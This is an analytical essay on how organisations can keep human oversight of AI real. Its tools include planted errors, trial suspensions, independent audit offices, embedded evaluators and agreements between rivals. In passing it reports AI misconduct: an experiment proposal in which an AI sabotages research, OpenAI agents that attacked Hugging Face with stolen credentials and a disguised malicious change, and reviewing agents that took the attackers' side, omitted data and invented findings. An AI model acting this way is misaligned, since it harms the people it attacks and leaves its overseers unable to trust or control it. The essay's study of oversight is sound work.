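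Planted images might also make people less likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a series of experiments published in 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop volunteers from missing rare targets. Most failed, but short bursts of practice worked. During breaks from the main task, the volunteers searched pictures where targets were common and got full feedback. Afterwards they were more willing to report a target, even when targets were rare again and they got no feedback.

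That is encouraging, but people who report targets more readily also raise more false alarms. It is also hard to prove that planted images help screeners catch more real bombs, because real bombs are so rare.

Suppose the treaty agency produces 600 draft findings a year, and someone outside the board adds 30 more that contain serious mistakes. The overseer in the earlier example caught about 10% of her good delegate's errors. A board that performed like her would catch about 3 of the 30, even if its members signed every draft. The governments would learn far more from that count than from the signatures. The count could easily go from 3 to 6 by luck from one year to the next, so the agency should add up the results over several years.

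The agency would have to withdraw the planted findings before any government relied on them. It should also base some of them on real past mistakes, because test designers can't think of every kind of error. If every planted error had the same style, members would learn to spot the style.

Chan and colleagues suggest a harsher version for AI companies. The company would tell an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and count how often the company's oversight caught it. This would measure how well the oversight catches deliberate sabotage, but not whether AI systems would attempt sabotage unprompted. The artificial setting might also affect how they behave.

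### Flying by hand

Airlines have a similar problem keeping their pilots in practice. In January 2013 the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration sent airlines a safety alert about manual flying. The agency had analysed flight data and found that handling errors had increased. It warned that constant use of automation could leave pilots less able to recover quickly when something went wrong, and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand at suitable times, such as when workload was low.

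The alert only recommended that pilots practise flying by hand, so airlines could ignore it. Three years later the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the agency was not well placed to find out how often airline pilots flew by hand.

What people practise also matters. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study were much better at handling the controls than at navigating without the computer, so an hour of flying by hand on a clear day might mostly exercise the skill that lasts longest anyway. In 2022 the aviation agency published broader guidance on managing the whole flight path, including monitoring the automation as well as handling the controls.

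By the same reasoning, the treaty board's members and staff need to practise deciding which sites to inspect, reading images that nobody has annotated, and noticing missing evidence. The board gains little from practising how to debate a well-written draft.

### Suspending the AI systems on trial

The agency could go further and do part of its work without relying on the AI systems. Each quarter it would draw lots to choose a region. For six weeks its staff would choose the sites there, read the images and write the findings themselves. The AI systems would do the same work separately, and nobody would see their results until the board had made its decisions. The agency would then compare the two sets of findings before it published anything.

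Comparing the staff's findings with those of the AI systems before publication would prevent much of the harm that practice runs might do. The agency could still act on violations that only the systems found. It would also learn of a weakness in the systems if the staff found something they missed, which ordinary reviews might not have revealed.

The agency would also learn things that counting overrides could not show. It might find that only one analyst can still read radar images and that she retires in the spring, or that the supplier holds the only usable copy of the old inspection records. Either problem would be easy to fix if found during a trial, but much harder if found after the supplier had gone out of business.

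A trial would also show how much staff work a lapse would require. Suppose staff need 40 hours to produce a finding unaided. If the 81% of decisions that the board had given up by the ninth year returned to it, staff would have to produce 486 findings a year. That is about 19,400 hours of work, or roughly 11 full-time analysts. The governments could then decide whether to keep that many people, train a reserve, or accept that the agency would handle only the most serious cases for a while. Without such a figure, they could not check a supplier's claim that no lapse was possible.

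The trial would have to be a real suspension. When Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, surveillance continued under an earlier court approval, so the intelligence agencies got little practice in working without that surveillance. If the staff did badly, the agency should compare their results with their earlier ones as well as with those of the AI systems. The Polish clinics noticed a possible loss of skill only because they had figures from before the software arrived and kept switching it off on some days.

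A six-week trial in one region can't prove that the agency could run everything without its AI systems, because staff could concentrate all their effort on that region and would know that the systems were coming back. A few longer or wider trials would be more convincing, but also more disruptive.

### Why a required signature is not enough

A simpler defence is to require a named person to approve every important decision. That person then has the right to refuse, and everyone knows whom to question afterwards. But the person can follow the rule without exercising any judgment.

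In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of governments' algorithms. Some restrict decisions that a computer makes alone. Others require officials to keep their discretion, or require human input to be meaningful. Green found that the policies rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong and correcting for its biases.

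He also argues that such policies can do harm. An agency may adopt a faulty system because it expects the person who signs off to catch the mistakes. If she doesn't, the agency and the supplier can blame her. Requiring a signature could therefore speed up a drift of authority by making each transfer look safe.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to review the plan and approve or reject it. Planted errors and trial suspensions could supply the evidence about oversight. The agency would need to repeat them after adopting the system, because people who oversee an algorithm well in its first month may not do so in its fifth year.

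Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design systems that the act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other physical traits, at least two competent people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

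The article also says that overseers should be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. This is sensible, but instructions and training don't reliably prevent the tendency, which affects pairs of people as well as individuals.

Article 14 mostly concerns what people must be able to do. A benefits office could meet it with a well-designed override button that nobody had pressed in four years. The article doesn't require the office to plant errors, measure how often review changes a decision, or run the service without the system for a week. The act separately requires the office to keep the system's automatic logs, but only for an appropriate period of at least six months. An office that kept them for the minimum would have no baseline for measuring drift over several years.

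Nobody will know for some time how well the article works. Its duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a law that took effect on 27 July delayed them, as the *National Law Review* reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk uses, including decisions about benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices. Regulators could use the delay to ask for evidence of which problems human overseers catch in practice.

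### Gaming the gauge

People who know what a measure counts can change the count without changing anything else. If the governments said they would renew the AI systems' powers only when the board overruled at least 2% of drafts, members could meet the target by rewriting a few unimportant sentences. They could make their reviews look longer by leaving files open over lunch. The supplier might also send a few poor drafts for them to reject.

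Some figures are harder to fake than others. A member who overrules drafts at random can catch more planted errors only by also rejecting many good drafts, and she can't prepare for a random sample that somebody else draws. Comparing several figures also helps. If overrides tripled but the board caught no more planted errors, the governments should ask what it had been overruling. Chan and colleagues likewise think their measures work best together, because one can make up for another's weaknesses.

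The governments would also do better to use the figures to decide when to ask questions, rather than to set a pass mark. A board that must explain a falling number has less reason to falsify it than one that loses its budget when the number falls. But as long as the board or the supplier gains from a good result, neither should control the baseline, choose the planted errors or decide which figures to publish. Chan and colleagues say companies may omit weak test results, and suggest that governments could collect some measures confidentially and publish only industry totals.

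### What practice costs

Practising without AI slows an organisation and may make its work worse for a time. If the treaty agency did 30 of its 600 findings a year unaided, at 40 hours each, the work would take 1,200 hours, about two thirds of one analyst's working year. That seems worthwhile for an agency whose mistakes could affect a war, but a small company might reasonably decide it can't spare the time.

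Practising without software may also harm people. A doctor who turns off helpful software to keep her skills may miss a growth in a patient who did not volunteer to be part of her training. She could more safely examine the bowel unaided first and then turn the software on for a second look, or practise on recordings. The treaty agency can similarly protect the governments by comparing results before it publishes them. A trading firm whose software acts in milliseconds has no time for this and would have to practise in a simulation.

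Competition makes it harder to keep paying for practice. Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits on AI often sacrifice something of value, and that the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get round them. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The same incentive would apply to required practice, and the long, realistic exercises would probably disappear first because they cost the most. An airline that gives its pilots time to fly by hand may have to compete with one that doesn't, unless a regulator requires both to do it.

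No organisation can keep every skill its machines have replaced, and it shouldn't try. The treaty agency can do without people who know how to develop photographic film, but it needs people who can tell whether a government is hiding missiles, because without them the board's right to reject a finding would be worth very little. The board should list the skills it needs to keep while it still employs people who know what the work involves.

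## Offices paid to object, and agreements that spread the cost

Gauges and practice runs help only if somebody acts on the results. At the treaty agency, the board and the director would have to act, but both benefit from the transfers. Nobody's job there depends on noticing that the board decides less than it used to. If the agency slowed down to keep people in charge, it alone would bear the disadvantages.

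The governments could deal with the first problem by hiring an opponent. The second is harder, because it needs an agreement among rivals.

### Hiring an opponent

Suppose the governments set up a small office outside the agency to look for decisions that the board formally makes but no longer controls. Its budget is fixed for six years. Its staff can read any file, interview anyone, plant errors and order a trial suspension of the AI systems. They publish what they find, and the board has to reply, but they can't overrule the board.

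The office would give its head the motive to resist that individual members of Congress lacked. With the same invented numbers as before, resisting is worthwhile for anyone who would personally gain more than 100 if it succeeded. The head of an office whose reputation depends on finding lost authority might gain that much. She would not need to be loyal to the board, and she could start work without waiting for a complaint.

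An office with this incentive may report lost authority where there is none. Suppose that 5 in every 100 transfers do real damage to the board's control, and that the office objects to 90% of those and to 20% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 23 objections, fewer than 5 of them right, and the board would soon stop listening. If a more cautious office objected to only 70% of the damaging transfers but just 2% of the harmless ones, about two thirds of its objections would be right. The office's reputation should therefore depend on its accuracy, and someone else should re-examine a sample of its objections and of the transfers it let through.

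Audit offices are a working model. The head of Britain's National Audit Office is an officer of the House of Commons and chooses which programmes to examine. A parliamentary commission, rather than the Treasury, reviews the office's budget. The law bars him from questioning the merits of a department's policy objectives, which keeps auditors out of party politics. The same restriction would hinder a search for lost authority, because an auditor would normally count a delegation as a success if ministers had chosen it and it saved money. The treaty office would therefore need explicit permission to ask whether the board could still reach a different answer.

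### What fiscal councils have achieved

A fiscal council is a public body of experts that checks a government's budget plans and forecasts. Public debt can build up through yearly decisions without anyone aiming for the total. Authority can be lost in much the same way, so these councils are a fairly close comparison.

In a 2018 International Monetary Fund working paper, *Independent Fiscal Councils: Recent Trends and Performance*, Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues found that countries with councils tended to have more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, and to comply better with their own fiscal rules. Earlier IMF work by Debrun and Tidiane Kinda had found that merely having a council made no clear difference. The councils associated with better budgets had features such as legal independence and a strong presence in public debate.

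These are correlations, and a government that already wants to control its spending is more likely both to set up a council and to forecast honestly even without one. Since 2013, European law has required euro-area countries to use forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed, so some of them had little choice about setting up a council. But that requirement arrived with other new budget rules after a debt crisis, and it is hard to separate their effects.

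Two episodes show how much a council's work depends on its protection. Hungary's council had worked for about two years when parliament took away its staff and most of its role, after it criticised the government's plans in 2010. In September 2022 Britain's Chancellor announced very large tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, although the office had offered to prepare one. Government bond prices fell sharply, and the government abandoned most of the cuts within weeks. The missing forecast was probably only one reason for the fall, since the size of the cuts also alarmed investors. In 2024 Parliament changed the law so that the office must publish an assessment if a government announces large measures without asking for one.

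A council of this kind can inform people who might stop a budget, but it can't stop one itself. Bond investors read its forecasts closely because they lose money if a government borrows recklessly. Hardly anyone has a comparable stake in whether a treaty board makes its own decisions, so the new office would need an audience as well as funding. The most likely audience is governments that fear a rival will cheat.

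### Whether a paid objector can be convincing

Organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues Keith Brown and John Rogers compared people playing this role with people who sincerely disagreed. They tried three versions of the role, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any version of the devil's advocate.

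One likely reason is that people can discount an argument when they know someone was required to make it. A board could also feel it had considered the opposing case because an official had read it out.

The experiment is limited evidence about public offices because the discussions were short and the researchers counted ideas rather than checking whether anyone made a better decision. The advocates also brought only arguments, whereas an auditor can bring evidence, such as a file that the board approved in four minutes. Still, the experiment suggests that the treaty office's staff should not have to oppose every transfer. They should be free to say that one looks fine, so that the board has a reason to worry when they don't. The office might also hire the analyst whose contract lapsed, since her dissent would be more sincere than that of a colleague whose turn it was to disagree.

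### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Both companies then signed a voluntary White House accord that included independent evaluation. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the one-page accord did not specify how to carry it out.

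OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. METR will study the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

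The assessors can see a good deal, but less than an employee can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out many of the terms. Apollo has six people for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring records. METR can set its own priorities within the training run. But Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

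Access to staff is especially restricted. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. These limits would hamper anyone looking for a drift of authority, because an engineer is more likely to tell a colleague that nobody reads the reviews now than to write it in a safety document. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

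Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, though readers may not learn what the information was.

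None of the terms that Mowshowitz quotes would let an assessor halt a training run or block a release. Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, come closest to having a veto. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, both must approve the risk report when Anthropic decides to proceed partly because its models add little to the risk that other developers already create. An outside party must also review a report on a highly capable model if Anthropic has redacted it heavily.

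The evaluators' influence therefore depends, like a fiscal council's, on what they can publish. Amodei had said they should publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet in early October both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

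Financial ties between evaluators and developers are another difficulty. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Anthropic itself has proposed rules that would require large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient. Such a system would be closer to the audit office, which doesn't get its budget from the departments it audits.

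OpenAI also dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, the assessors will learn less from the staff they are allowed to interview, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

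Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because the assessors are good and OpenAI let them in voluntarily, but he says it falls short of what Altman promised. That seems fair. The programme will be easier to judge once Apollo and METR have published findings that OpenAI would have preferred to keep private.

### When the watchers rely on what they watch

An office that looks for misplaced reliance on AI may come to rely on AI itself, as some of the best-qualified people already have. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their inquiry into the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done. An estimate in Albergotti (2026), *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, puts the records' combined length at roughly 10,000 novels.

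The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. They checked what they could, but say they had to defer substantially to the agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of records.

The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. The first agent to analyse the case did not make clear that the change was malicious. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made the change sound too alarming,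 because the attacker had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on an unauthorised message board.

Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had lied. They also say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without the model. Refusing to use AI would therefore have left them with a much slower inquiry, or none on that scale, rather than a more reliable one.

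A reviewer that uses the same model as the system under review can miss that model's mistakes. Suppose 2% of the treaty agency's 600 yearly findings, or 12, are seriously wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would leave 2 or 3. But if the reviewer uses the agency's model and can't see 9 of the 12, because whatever misled the model the first time misleads it again, then catching 80% of the other 3 still leaves nearly 10 wrong findings, and the agency could say that every finding had passed an independent review.

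Using another company's model should help, although models trained on similar material may make similar mistakes. A better safeguard is the random sample that people examine before they see any AI analysis. The British budget office works in a somewhat similar way. It depends on officials in the tax and benefits departments for much of its detailed forecasting, but employs enough economists to check their figures.

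Kulveit and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because human review of the state's AI systems may come to depend on more AI. A second office watching the first would not help if both used the same tools. The last reviewers have to be people who can check at least a small part of the work for themselves.

Evaluators can also depend on the company's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after the next incident. They say this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An office with a legal right of entry would not have to weigh this risk, because it would not need an invitation.

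### The cost of holding back alone

Even a perfect objector may lose the argument if keeping people in charge puts the organisation at a disadvantage. Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the company dropped that promise in February 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argues in its new policy that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work later in 2026, but only temporarily and after breaches.

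The disadvantage can matter even if no organisation changes its policy. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One requires people to make all important decisions, and grows by 3% a year. The other delegates freely to AI and grows by 5%. The first country's share of their combined output falls from half to about 40% after 20 years and a third after 36. It has kept its policy and its people are richer than before, but people control a shrinking share of the two economies.

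This is the main reason Kulveit and colleagues call limits on AI influence "stopgaps". The limits they discuss include laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation. They warn that if only some countries adopt such limits, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence.

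The argument is persuasive for firms and states in close competition, but many public bodies have no such rivals. A criminal court can take a year over a case without losing it to a faster court. Human control can also make a result more valuable. Governments may trust a treaty finding more if they know people examined the evidence, and they may be willing to wait for it. Even where the argument holds, limits can be useful as a stopgap. Kulveit and colleagues say limits may be important steps towards something more robust, and that the success of these limits will depend on international coordination.

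When rivals coordinate, each still gives up whatever speed or savings the AI would have brought, but none falls behind the others. The same would have been true of the three parties in the legislature.

### An agreement about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is perhaps the clearest example of rivals agreeing not to delegate a particular function to AI.

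Governments face some pressure to delegate this decision. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a president would have only part of that time to decide whether to respond. A faster system might seem safer to a government that feared losing its weapons in a first strike. But a false alarm could destroy both countries, and few leaders want to give their most important power to a machine. Each side therefore has good reasons to keep the promise even if it doubts that the other will, so the statement is weak evidence that rivals could agree to keep people in charge of work where delegation would benefit them, such as designing weapons or running a port.

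Verification is extremely difficult because inspectors can use satellite photographs to count missile silos but not to check the software in a command centre, and neither government would let the other examine that software. A visitor who saw two officers with their keys still wouldn't know who chose the information on their screens.

The wording also allows authority to drift from people to AI. The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a president relies on others to detect an attack, judge whether it is real and prepare a list of responses. If AI took over all of those steps and gave him four minutes to approve its recommendation, he would still formally control the decision, but he might have no more real authority than an overseer who signs what she has not examined. A more useful agreement would specify which of the earlier steps also require people and how much time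 they must have.

The statement is not a treaty and set up no inspections, and Biden left office two months later, so its standing in 2026 depends on whether each government still treats it as policy. In December 2024 Congress also passed a law declaring it U.S. policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could build on this without inspections by telling the other side in advance which steps its officers perform and inviting observers to an exercise. That would not prove what happens in a crisis, but a later government that removed those officers would be departing from a publicly described procedure.

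### Transfers worth making

Some authority ought to move. If the treaty agency's AI systems catch a hidden missile that its staff would have missed, a rule that keeps the staff in charge also does harm, and other people may die because of it. An office paid to find lost authority would have objected to the decline of the British Crown, even though that decline left power with politicians whom voters can dismiss. A board that insists on deciding everything will also decide much of it badly, because people have limited attention.

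An objection to a transfer of authority therefore needs more than the fact that it happened. The transfer seems legitimate if the holder made an informed decision to grant it, its scope is known, and somebody has tested a way to reverse it.

Britain's politicians set interest rates until 1997, and were tempted to cut them before elections. That year a new government openly announced that the central bank would set them instead, and Parliament passed the change as the Bank of England Act 1998. The grant of authority was informed, because people knew which decision was moving and why. It was also limited, since the government still sets the inflation target that the Bank must meet.

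The act also lets the Treasury take back control in extreme economic circumstances by giving the Bank instructions. These lapse after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after three months in any case. No government used this power in its first 25 years, so it doesn't strictly meet the third condition. Using it for practice might panic investors and do more harm than good, but officials could rehearse in private by choosing an interest rate from the same evidence as the Bank and comparing the results. That would show whether the Treasury still employed people who could set rates.

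A stricter test makes sense when the delegate is harder to replace or understand. The Bank's committee publishes its reasons, and many economists outside it could do the job. The treaty agency's supplier may be the only company that can run its systems, and most of the inspectors who used to do the work have retired.

The board's forty quarterly votes fail all three conditions. The members never saw the total, overlooked how the choice of sites would shape their remaining decisions, and did not test a way to reverse course while they still had the staff to do so.

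The agency could still put the matter to the governments, telling them what share of the original decisions the AI systems now make, how often the systems are wrong, and what a six-week suspension had shown. The governments might decide to take back only the most serious cases and leave the rest to the systems. The systems would then keep most of the authority that had drifted to them, but somebody would have decided for the first time that they should have it.
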